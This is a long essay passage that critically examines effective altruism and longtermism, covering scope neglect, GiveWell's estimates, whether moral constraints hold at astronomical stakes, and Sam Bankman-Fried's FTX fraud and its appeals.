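Much of their case starts from scope neglect, the tendency to care roughly as much about a few victims as about many. In the best-known experiment, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 people in two shopping malls. Participants read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that the government could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the covers. One group read that the covers would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000.

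| Birds saved each year | Mean answer | Median answer | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The researchers left out refusals, protests and extreme answers, which removed 29% of the replies. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

Exxon paid for this research after its tanker, the *Exxon Valdez*, spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The company expected a damages claim based on a similar survey, so it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable, though one of the researchers says it put no pressure on them. The wording is a bigger problem, because people also read that the dead birds made up "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million on that migration route. Someone who cares more about the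 flock's survival than about each duck could sensibly give much the same answer in all three cases.

That excuse is less convincing for a second experiment by the same team, in which people offered no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone. The experiment also showed how unreliable such answers are. When asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% of people agreed, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure offered at least that much.

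Other economists doubt that the effect is general. Richard Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, countered the claim that few independent tests existed by listing more than 30 that compared separate groups of people. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that separate groups offered more to protect a larger set of species, although people who valued both sets did not. So people respond to numbers only sometimes, and defenders can fairly say that such an inconsistent feeling is a poor guide to where help is most needed.

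Defenders of calculation expect refusing to calculate to work worst for victims nobody sees. A child abroad may at least appear on the news, but a farmed shrimp almost never does, and people born in 2200 can't complain or vote. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think* that people who say such interests can't be quantified end up giving them "precisely zero weight". He had just given $1,000 to a shrimp charity, based on an estimate that each dollar prevents about 500 hours of severe suffering. If you think an hour of a shrimp's suffering matters one ten-thousandth as much as an hour of a person's, his donation is equivalent to preventing 50 hours of severe human suffering. You may still prefer another charity, but you can now compare it with that estimate.

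"Zero" is an exaggeration, because someone can give to both a hospice and an animal shelter without an exchange rate between them. One reader of the essay objected that many of these estimates are gut feelings with a number attached. Another pointed out that people can suspend judgement about the total effects of their acts and decide on other grounds, such as the moral views they find most convincing. Chappell answered that he also worries about too much quantification in practice, and was disputing only the claim that different values can't be quantified even in principle.

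### Why a rough number may be better than none

Scott Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, goes further and defends using numbers that are more or less invented. Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, uses a standard problem about breast cancer. Suppose 1% of women screened have the disease, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also comes back positive for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, and so will about 95 of the 990 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has about an 8 in 103 chance, or 7.8%, of having cancer, but most doctors guess around 80%.

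Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common breast cancer is and makes up a figure of 3%. Her calculation gives about 20%. She is wrong by a factor of more than two, but much closer than colleagues who relied on their experience.

A number also makes it harder to change your mind without admitting it. Alexander mentions people who approve of a war under their own party's president and are horrified by the same war under the next one. They would find this harder if they had first written down how much suffering they thought the war caused. Once a figure is written down, others can replace it with a better one. Alexander thinks medicine developed this way, from crude scoring rules to formulas that now sometimes beat the doctor's own judgement.

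Alexander's readers found two weaknesses in using invented numbers. First, if someone says that a computer has a 0.05 chance of breaking down this month, listeners may assume the figure came from a manual. Alexander agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented. Second, when two options look almost equal, a tiny change in an invented number can reverse the decision, so people should try several numbers and see whether the decision changes. One reader suggested being wary of any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below one in 10,000. Greaves and MacAskill's central estimate for AI, that $1 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, is below that threshold.

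Alexander similarly warned that it is easy to calculate your way into giving everything you own to "a crazy cult". He thought gut feeling was good at preventing this, and wanted people to consult it as well as their calculations. His argument is therefore strongest for ordinary quantities, like the frequency of a disease, where even a careless guess is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Chappell's four claims

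Effective altruists don't need invented numbers to defend their basic ideas. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, discusses four ideas that have drawn hostility and argues that people can disagree about the details of each, but "the core idea can't reasonably be rejected". He describes the underlying philosophy as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits", which leaves people free to keep moral constraints and to spend most of their lives on other things.

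The first idea is setting priorities. Chappell writes that "we should generally try to achieve more good rather than less". A former head of Oxfam GB objected that this would mean abandoning children in South Sudan, where schooling is expensive, for children in Bangladesh, where it is cheap. Chappell replies that a charity with a limited budget abandons somebody whatever it does. If the same money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children out of school.

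He then discusses earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He thinks it is hard to deny that "helping people indirectly is still a morally good and worthwhile thing to do". The argument applies only to careers that are permissible to begin with, so it doesn't justify working as a hitman and donating the fees.

Chappell says that as long as there are billionaires, we should want them to "spend their money in ways that effectively help others". People can believe this and also campaign for a system that would produce fewer billionaires.

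The last idea is longtermism. Chappell writes that "distance in time seems no more intrinsically significant than distance in space", but he recognizes that this doesn't settle whether it is bad if future people never exist. He suggests a middle position, in which people who already exist count for more but additional happy lives are still good. He argues that those who think such lives are neutral must accept that a future utopia is no better than "a barren, lifeless rock". He leaves open how to act on longtermism, and admits that a person could accept it and still have very little idea what to do.

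Chappell also answers critics such as Crary, who say that effective altruists can't see the need for political change. He argues that effective altruists should work for such change if the evidence suggests it would do more good than the alternatives, and that otherwise the critics have no grounds for recommending it. This works against critics who share his idea of doing good, but it won't satisfy those who think that victims of injustice have a claim to redress even when helping someone else would do more good, though he allows that such obligations might come first.

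Most of this is convincing, partly because Chappell claims so little. He defends *some* version of effective altruism and leaves the movement "as it actually exists" to sociology. But whether the ideas create moral blind spots depends largely on what people do once they hold them. A billionaire can accept all four claims and still treat his donations as a licence to behave badly. Mounk notes in *The problem with effective altruism* that earning to give set the course of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried's life. Chappell can rightly say that fraud was never a permissible career, but that doesn't tell us how often the advice leads people to forget that the career must be permissible.

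He also applies the complaint about consequences to the critics themselves. If they talk one person out of donating an extra $50,000 a year to GiveWell's best charities, he says, they are causally responsible for about ten deaths a year. He concludes that the movement's political opponents have very likely caused the deaths of a great many children. But he doesn't estimate how many donors they discouraged, which he would need to do to establish that claim. He would also have to subtract any harm their warnings prevented.

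### The charitable record

The number of deaths in Chappell's example comes from GiveWell's estimates, which are also the best evidence that calculation helps people. GiveWell (2021) estimates the average cost of saving a life through each of its four top charities, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. It last updated these figures in November 2025.

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
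| Malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Payments to encourage vaccination | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 |

A net costs about $6 to deliver, so the figure for nets implies that saving one life takes roughly 900 nets. Most of the children who sleep under them would have survived without them.

GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to these charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives. The following year it directed $427 million, for the first time mostly to other programmes, and its *Metrics Report 2025* estimates that this money will save about 86,000 lives. In July 2026, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced a one-off increase that will nearly double the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It believes its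 earlier funding saved more than 100,000 lives, most of which are presumably also in GiveWell's total.

GiveWell estimates the number of survivors by modelling how many deaths each programme prevents, not by counting individuals. It calls its estimates "often highly uncertain" and rounds them so that they don't look too exact. Costs also vary a lot by place. Two grants for the same malaria medicine, made in the same month, cost about $3,500 per life saved in one Nigerian state and $6,500 in Togo. For money it directed before 2020, GiveWell assumed the average cost-effectiveness of 2021. But even if the total is three times too high, more than 110,000 people will live who would otherwise have died.

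None of this depends on longtermism. The programmes help people who are alive now or will be born soon, and the case for them would be just as strong if humanity had only a century left. The same is true of the 25 million treatments for parasitic infections and the clean water for 5 million people that Alexander credits to the movement.

### Learning from earlier reformers

Critics often compare rationalists with earlier reformers who wanted to rebuild society on rational lines and did terrible damage. Alexander answers them in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. He had reviewed books about several of these reformers, including the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb and the architect Le Corbusier, to find out how they went wrong. He says that, to avoid a repeat, many rationalists publish lists of their past mistakes and readily invoke "Chesterton's fence", the principle that you shouldn't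 tear down an old institution until you know why people built it. He still expects rationalists to make horrendous mistakes, but thinks they will be "new mistakes".

The first reader to comment accused Alexander of inventing a weak critic to refute. Will Wilkinson, one of the critics Alexander linked to, had apparently doubted that getting the right answer to everything is a sensible goal, which is a different criticism from the one Alexander answered. Another reader, who supported Alexander, distinguished what rationalists do from what they have discussed and know about. That distinction is the main difficulty with Alexander's argument, because a reader can agree with all of Yudkowsky's warning about self-deceiving revolutionaries and still think it describes someone else. Alexander partly concedes this when he says that knowing about some mistakes doesn't help people avoid them. His reading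 list is good evidence that rationalists take the danger seriously, but to show that they have escaped it he would need to compare their conduct with other people's.

### Are there more wrongdoers than elsewhere?

Every large moral movement has had members who stole, lied or killed, and churches and charities still employ some of them. Defenders therefore say that one notorious case proves little, and that critics should show that effective altruists do wrong more often than comparable people. The essay *Freddie deBoer is wrong about effective altruism* argues that even if the Red Cross had inspired a massive fraudster, giving to it would still be a good way to save lives.

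Effective altruists have tried to find suitable comparisons. *YCombinator fraud rates* looks at companies backed by YCombinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, and estimates that 1–2% of those worth at least $100 million have faced serious allegations of fraud. Suppose that a movement includes ten founders of such companies, and that its ideas make them neither more nor less honest than other founders. At a rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of the ten companies faces such an allegation is

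1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

One scandal among ten founders would therefore be unlucky but not astonishing. With so few founders, though, one fraud more or less would greatly change the movement's apparent fraud rate.

The signatories of the Giving Pledge, very rich people who have promised to give away most of their wealth, are a larger group. According to *Rates of criminality amongst Giving Pledge signatories*, 25% of them have been accused of financial misconduct and 10% have been convicted. A lawyer who commented on the post disputed its comparison with the public, pointing out that 8% of American adults have a felony conviction and that the post seemed to count lost civil cases as convictions. Even so, the post gives no reason to think that generous billionaires are more honest than other rich people. This supports the defence of effective altruism a little, because the movement's donors may be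 no worse than other rich people. But a movement that depends on a few huge donors should still check on them as carefully as a bank would.

A comparison of rates leaves out how much damage each wrongdoer does and whether effective altruism's ideas contributed. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and one of the movement's main funders, wrote after FTX collapsed that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient rationalisation, and that "Either is bad" (Fortune, 2022). If he is right, an average rate of fraud among effective altruists would not be reassuring, because they could reduce it by changing what they teach.

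### From malaria to the far future

In his 2023 essay *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Alexander complained that effective altruists could save 200,000 lives and "people will just not notice", because everyone was talking about scandals. Commenting on a repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the forecaster Eli Lifland agreed that the movement had done some really good things but denied that this showed it had been good for the world overall. Surveys suggest that most of its leaders and most committed members think longtermist causes matter more than global health. If so, any judgment of the movement has to include their work on AI, which could turn out to have done far more good than malaria nets, or far more harm.

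The success of the nets is also weak evidence about that work, because GiveWell reached its recommendations in a different way. GiveWell has described its approach as closer to investigative journalism than to formal estimation. *On Fudge Factors* quotes it as saying that people who rely only on an explicit expected-value formula, with guesses for many of the inputs, are often making "a fundamental mistake". GiveWell can also check some of what it pays for. In Uganda, surveyors go from house to house to see whether families still have their nets and are using them, but nobody can check effects a thousand years from now in this way.

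Chappell replies that if longtermism's assumptions have even a 1% chance of being right, the expected benefit is still astronomical. He thinks people who confidently prefer malaria nets are the ones taking an extreme position, because they must consider those assumptions almost impossible.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks a longtermist project will probably achieve nothing. It doesn't answer a reader of his essay who was unsure whether many such projects do more good than harm. If a project has a 1% chance of saving the future and a 1% chance of ruining it, and the two outcomes are equally large, its expected value is zero however many people the future holds. If the chance of ruin is 1.1%, the expected value is hugely negative, and a donor would need to tell 1% from 1.1% to know which case they were in.

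## Whether moral constraints hold when the whole future is at stake

A donor who can't tell a 1% chance of saving the future from a 1.1% chance of ruining it might follow fixed rules instead, refusing to kill, lie or steal whatever the estimated consequences. Most longtermists say they accept such rules. Critics such as Torres and Crary answer that hardly any rule will hold when 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. Who is right depends on why people should follow the rule, because only some of the reasons for following a rule get weaker as the stakes rise.

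### What Greaves and MacAskill exempt

Greaves and MacAskill use what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument to move from claims about which options are best to claims about what people ought to do. Its main premise is that people ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. They argue that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions, since choosing a charity or a career doesn't normally require violating a serious constraint.

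You can accept all of this and still think that torture is always wrong, or that a parent may always save their own child first. Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the premise "compatible with outright absolutism". He was answering the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who thinks people must help others often enough but have no general duty to do what is best. Chappell imagines someone whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. He says that refusing to press it because of a personal commitment to promoting music would hardly be decent.

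Greaves and MacAskill also discuss atrocities in a footnote about the French Revolution. They think that even if the revolution helped to make the world more democratic, that did not justify the guillotine. In their view, rules against such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

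Greaves and MacAskill don't say how serious a constraint has to be to hold when the whole future is at stake, though, and one of their examples suggests that many constraints won't. Kant held that you shouldn't lie even to save a friend's life, and they mention this as a case where a rule ought to respond to the stakes. If one friend's life can outweigh the rule against lying, millions of expected lives presumably can too. The critics' charge against Greaves and MacAskill therefore fails for killing and torture, but it has some force for smaller wrongs, such as exaggerating a project's chances to a donor.

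### Absolute prohibitions

An absolute prohibition holds however much good someone could do by breaking it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) point out in *Deontological ethics* that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally treated the intentional killing of innocent people this way. For anyone who accepts that prohibition, the size of the future makes no difference to whether such killing is permissible.

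Many people stop agreeing that moral constraints hold when they picture a bad enough case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the stock example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless somebody tortures one innocent person. Many would consider a theory absurd if it forbade the torture, and if the threat were extinction, obeying the constraint would let everybody die instead of a million people.

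The philosopher John Taurek argued that two deaths aren't twice as bad as one, because each victim loses only their own life and nobody suffers the total. If he is right, absolutists can deny that astronomical stakes ever arise. But then we would also have no reason, based on numbers alone, to save five people from a runaway trolley rather than one. Most deontologists, as philosophers call believers in moral constraints, won't accept that conclusion.

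Absolute rules also cover less than they seem to. A donor who moves money from bednets to AI safety doesn't intend any child's death, and the director of a virus laboratory doesn't intend an accident, so a ban on intentional killing applies to neither. Extending the ban to every act that might kill would rule out driving. An exception for risks of one in a million or less would allow it, but if a million drivers each take a one-in-a-million risk, they will probably kill somebody. Absolutism rules out the massacre that Torres fears, but not the neglect and risk-taking that are much more likely to tempt longtermists.

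### Rules that give way at a threshold

In *Deontology*, Rawling describes a softer kind of rule, the threshold constraint, which forbids certain acts unless obeying the rule would have bad enough consequences. For example, you may not torture one person to save two others, but perhaps you may do it to save a thousand. In some versions, the threshold depends on how serious the wrong is, so a theft is easier to justify than a killing.

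Suppose the rule against killing gives way once a million expected lives are at stake. This sounds strict, since it forbids killing one person to save half a million. But if 10¹⁶ future lives are possible, the probability *p* of saving them that is enough to break the rule is given by

10¹⁶ × p = 10⁶, so p = 10⁻¹⁰

or one chance in ten billion. The answer changes with the number of lives that count.

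| Lives that count | Chance of saving them that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate) | 1 in 100 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's modest estimate) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10²⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate) | 1 in a billion billion |

A realistic case can reach the threshold of one in ten billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $10,000 on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by that amount, so someone who murdered a relative for a $10,000 inheritance and donated it all to AI safety would reach the threshold. Greaves and MacAskill would reply that there are honest ways to raise $10,000 and that murder has other bad effects, which this calculation leaves out. Both points are true, but a rule against murder shouldn't depend on them.

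Raising the threshold creates a different problem, because it makes the rule nearly absolute in cases where the whole future is not at stake. To allow breaking the rule only when doing so has at least a 1% chance of saving the future, we would have to set the threshold at 10¹⁴ lives, more than 10,000 times the number of people now alive. Then nobody could break the rule even to stop a war that would kill a billion people, if the survivors would recover.

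Thresholds had problems before anyone applied them to the far future. It is hard to explain why a threshold should be set at a thousand lives and not nine hundred. And if a crowd in danger is one person short of the threshold, someone could push one more person into danger and so make it permissible to kill an innocent bystander to save them all. Longtermism makes this sort of manipulation easier, because a slightly higher estimate of the number of future people is enough to reach the threshold.

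### What might not count towards the threshold

A threshold deontologist can refuse to let merely possible people count in favour of breaking a rule. The murder for $10,000 then counts as saving only 0.8 expected lives, far short of a million. The deontologist can still take the future into account, since possible people might give us a reason to donate without giving us a reason to kill.

Greaves and MacAskill argue against leaving possible people out of our duties altogether. Almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who aren't yet born, and any climate policy will affect which people are born, yet governments clearly ought to act. This is a good argument that possible people can give us duties, but it doesn't show that they can cancel somebody's right not to be killed.

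Floris (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that people in the distant future already have rights as "expected persons", but less stringent ones than people alive today. If we applied this as a discount and counted each future life as a thousandth of a present one, the probability needed to justify breaking the rule would rise from one in ten billion to one in ten million. That is still tiny, so a discount would have to be much steeper to protect the rule.

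Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill observe that it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one in a million risk of death, but that few everyday decisions depend on a chance of one in ten billion. If we ignore chances below one in a million, the murder for $10,000 is no longer permissible. But the rule would still allow a far larger crime that raised $1 billion for AI safety, because that money would change the risk by one in 100,000.

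Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* gives a more promising reason to resist the arithmetic. He uses the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we ought to rescue Jones however many viewers the match has, so it seems trivial benefits can't add up to outweigh a grave harm.

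Mogensen accepts that with enough viewers, leaving Jones to suffer might produce the *better* outcome. Relieving a large crowd of slightly milder pain would be better than helping Jones, and relieving a still larger crowd of even milder pain would be better than that. If we continue this way, we eventually reach a vast audience enjoying a football match. He denies that our duties can be derived through the same series of steps.

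To show that duties needn't form a chain, he uses a train heading for five people. You should divert it towards one woman, killing her, rather than let it kill the five. But you should let it kill the five rather than save them by pushing the same woman in front of it, even if she would survive with terrible injuries. If duties formed a chain, it would follow that you should divert the train and kill her rather than push her and leave her alive. But pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

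Reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten billion gives each possible future person a one in ten billion chance of a life. If that counts as a trivial benefit, then 10¹⁶ such benefits can't justify a killing. Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning has implausible implications. One more British soldier in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to any particular person's prospects, yet they think he may still have had a duty to fight. They acknowledge that their examples don't involve giving up the chance to save many identified people. This difference matters here because a killing also has an identified victim.

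Threshold deontologists have reasonable ways to keep tiny probabilities from meeting the threshold, but these don't help with people who think the probability is large. Someone who sees a 10% chance that one killing would prevent human extinction expects it to save 800 million living people. To object, a threshold deontologist has to say that nobody should trust such an estimate enough to kill for it, which is a claim about human judgement and its results.

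### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

Yudkowsky justifies his rules in roughly this way. In a 2021 comment on *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, he wrote that the success of past plans to commit atrocities "for a brighter tomorrow" is hardly the reason we have a taboo against them. The general theory behind this kind of rule is older. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) distinguishes what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do.

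A *subjective* consequentialist tries, at every choice, to work out which act would do the most good. An *objective* consequentialist holds only that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person chooses it. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist wants to live a life that does the most good but knows that constant calculation can get in the way, just as a tightrope walker who starts thinking about the value of concentration may fall off.

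Railton applies this to a couple called Juan and Linda, who live apart and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her. He knows the fare would do more good overall if he gave it to Oxfam, where it could pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan does the wrong thing but should still have the kind of character that leads him to do it, because if he were less devoted to Linda he might become cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his whole life.

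The same reasoning supports being a person who doesn't lie or kill, even when doing so would help. Railton wants such commitments to be "sturdy", so that people sometimes keep them even when they know that breaking them would do more good. But he doesn't make the rules the standard of right and wrong, since he thinks following the best rules even if disaster follows is no more plausible than doing justice even if disaster follows.

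The obvious objection is that people will make exceptions to these rules when they most need to follow them. Juan's devotion means that one well isn't built. Railton says we must judge a disposition by how much good is at stake in each act, as well as by how often the act is right. If a disposition never to kill gives the right result 999 times but leads to the loss of the whole future on the thousandth, a longtermist will want a disposition that allows killing in that case.

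Railton can reply that exceptions also do harm, because people will misuse them. But suppose a genuine exception saves a million expected lives and each false alarm leads to ten deaths. The exception is then worth having even if 99,999 out of every 100,000 alarms are false. To defend a rule without exceptions, a longtermist has to argue that false alarms also endanger the future, perhaps by destroying the trust that people need to prevent extinction together. That may well be true, and the stakes would then be astronomical on both sides. But the rule would also depend on an estimate of how murder affects the chance of extinction, which is the kind of estimate the rule was meant to avoid.

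The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty. If someone robs you to protect the future, a defender of this kind of rule can say that the robber had a bad policy, but has trouble explaining why *you* in particular have a complaint. Some consequentialists wouldn't be troubled by this. Chappell (2026) argues in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* that either consequentialism is correct or "morality is lamentable", in which case kind people should coordinate against it. Coordinating to change a norm is very different from breaking one alone, but someone who finds constraints regrettable has less reason to look for faults in an argument for making an exception to them.

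### Uncertainty between moral theories

People who lean towards consequentialism are rarely certain of it, and their doubt might give them reason to respect moral constraints. Whether it does depends on how they combine conflicting moral theories.

One method is to treat theories like possible outcomes and multiply how much each theory thinks is at stake by one's credence in it. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory that makes a killing as bad as a million deaths and ignores merely possible people. You give the other 1% to total utilitarianism. A killing would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, which total utilitarians value at 100 million lives:

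- against the killing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- for the killing: 0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000

Your decision then depends on a theory you almost entirely reject. You could prevent this by treating the killing as infinitely bad, but by the same reasoning, you could never lie if you had even the slightest credence in an absolute ban on lying.

Another approach is to let moral theories vote. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tests voting methods on simple artificial agents facing a trolley that will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. In Nash voting, each theory has a limited number of votes. With only one decision to make, the theory with the highest credence won, however many people were on the track. When another decision with unknown stakes was to follow, the theories saved votes if the current stakes were low. Another method, variance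 voting, responded to the stakes in every case.

Neither method is an obvious safeguard. In a single Nash vote, a person who is 51% confident in constraints will never kill for the future, while a person who is 51% confident in utilitarianism will kill for the smallest net gain. A method that responds to the stakes avoids this sudden switch, but it lets very large futures influence the result again. Moral uncertainty can justify caution, but the answer depends on which method someone chooses.

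### Alexander's search for a deontological bar

Rationalists often call a moral constraint a "deontological bar". Even if we knew why such bars hold, we would still need to know which acts they forbid. Scott Alexander tried to work this out in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), partly because AI safety advocates who work with AI companies and those who campaign against the companies each worry that the other is crossing a bar.

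He begins with the assassination of elected leaders. There will always be someone with a gun who thinks a leader's policies are killing thousands of people. An assassin may be wrong about the consequences, but even one who is right should hold back, because far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to refrain from killing.

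This suggests the familiar test of acting only in ways you would want everyone to act. Alexander objects that Ukraine would then have to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did. He next considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This rule would let Ukraine keep its army, because other countries have armies too. But people who are eager to break a norm will always find signs that it has already collapsed. Alexander doesn't think the several attempts to assassinate Donald Trump, for example, give Republicans permission to retaliate.

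Another counterexample comes from his own blog. Bloggers spread mild misinformation all the time, so he would not be breaking a norm that bloggers actually follow if he exaggerated a good charity's benefits to get more donations, but he still thinks it would be wrong.

The best rule Alexander can find is to avoid anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that you would be cooperating while your enemy cheats. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army but doesn't let Alexander mislead his readers, because other bloggers' misinformation doesn't doom him to lose. Even if that misinformation took 10% of the votes from his political causes, he thinks this wouldn't justify spreading misinformation himself. He can't say what percentage would, and he doubts that any threshold would make it permissible.

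A Twitter poll asked people whether they would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Alexander notices that his rule seems to allow taking the job, since the norm against running the camp has already collapsed. To refuse, he would have to act as if everybody would follow his example, but that reasoning would again commit him to disarming Ukraine.

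This approach appeals to longtermists because it doesn't depend on the size of the future. Assassination would be just as disastrous as a general practice whether humanity had 10¹⁶ descendants or none. But the exception for people whose enemies cheat can make the stakes matter again. Someone who thinks the whole future depends on winning one election may feel that losing 10% of the vote is a very good reason to lie.

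### Whose beliefs decide?

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Alexander left out what the person acting believes. Nobody thinks there is a bar against working for a company that uses AI to help puppies, and any bar against supporting a company that might end the world should apply only to people who believe the company is that dangerous. If a bar depended on the real chance of harm instead, the essay argues, it would be consequentialism in disguise. Critics who think someone has misjudged the danger should therefore say so instead of accusing them of crossing a bar.

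On LessWrong, a commenter objected that rules exist to override people's own judgment, including their judgment that a rule is wrong in a particular case. The commenter added that rules help people with different beliefs and values cooperate, which they can't do if each person applies a rule according to their own beliefs. The essay's author answered that everyone can share a single rule even if breaking it depends on what a person believes. For example, a guest who drops a glass by accident doesn't break the rule against destroying the host's things, as they would by smashing it on purpose. Similarly, if two people make the same false statement, only the one who knows it is false breaks the rule against lying.

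The author is right about glasses and lies, where a person's beliefs determine what they are doing. But an assassin's belief that the killing will save the future is about whether the act is justified, and a constraint should override exactly that belief. Working for a dangerous company falls between these cases. An employee who honestly thinks the danger is small isn't knowingly risking everybody's life, but an employee who wants the job has a motive to think so. Drunk drivers often sincerely believe they are fit to drive, and the legal alcohol limit still applies to them.

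## Sam Bankman-Fried and the fraud at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where people bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency, and promised to give almost all of his fortune to causes that effective altruists favour. In October 2023 he told a New York jury that he had made mistakes but had not defrauded anyone. The jury convicted him, and critics of effective altruism now cite his case more than any other.

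Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, wrote that Bankman-Fried had used effective altruism "to justify running a fraudulent crypto empire". There is good evidence that the movement's ideas gave him a reason to get rich and helped him win people's trust, but it is much harder to establish that they persuaded him stealing was acceptable.

### Where the customers' money went

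Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and opened FTX in 2019. FTX told customers that their deposits belonged to them. But many customers' dollar deposits went into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and the exchange's software let Alameda withdraw money it didn't have. FTX automatically closed other traders' positions when their collateral ran out, but it exempted Alameda and eventually gave it a credit line of $65 billion.

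Alameda spent customers' money on stakes in other companies, property in the Bahamas, political donations and repayments on its own debts. In June 2022, after cryptocurrency prices fell, its lenders demanded billions of dollars back. Caroline Ellison, who then ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money. She drew up seven versions of a balance sheet to hide this, and he chose which one to send. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits that November, FTX was about $8 billion short and filed for bankruptcy.

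The jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. He also found that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand and tried to influence a witness.

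The defence argued that customers would get their money back. Most eventually recovered more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, partly because some of the investments, including a stake in Anthropic, did well. But they missed the large rise in cryptocurrency prices that followed. Kaplan replied that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence. Someone who believes in expected value should agree, because whether a bet was good depends on the odds and stakes when it was made, not on the result.

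Bankman-Fried made a similar argument on appeal and lost. On 12 June 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, the court found his claim that he could have repaid customers in full irrelevant, given the evidence of fraud. The judges were unanimous and called that evidence "conservatively stated, robust" (Hoffman 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Pardon Desperation Deepens as Second Circuit Denies Appeal*).

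He had applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026), although Donald Trump had told the New York Times in January that he didn't plan to grant one. In September, still in prison, he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asked whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in this kind of fraud trial and whether the forfeiture is constitutional.

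### What he believed about rules

Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he met effective altruists. His parents, both law professors at Stanford, were interested in utilitarianism, and on a student blog in 2012 he called himself an act utilitarian, someone who judges each act directly by its consequences. That year he had lunch with MacAskill, who suggested earning to give. He then worked at the trading firm Jane Street, where he gave away much of his salary, and later worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) before starting Alameda. Many of Alameda's first employees were effective altruists. According to Torres, MacAskill became Bankman-Fried's moral adviser and encouraged him to get rich for charity.

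Torres also cites MacAskill's paper on replaceability, which defended working for what he called "immoral organizations" in order to donate more. Its argument relies on someone else doing the job otherwise, which is also the utilitarian case for Williams's chemist George to take the weapons job. That argument doesn't excuse taking customers' deposits, because nobody else was going to steal them if Bankman-Fried didn't. MacAskill's 2022 book, published three months before FTX collapsed, also warned that calculations in favour of doing harm for a good cause are almost never correct in practice. MacAskill clearly influenced Bankman-Fried's choice of career, but there is no sign that he taught him to ignore the law.

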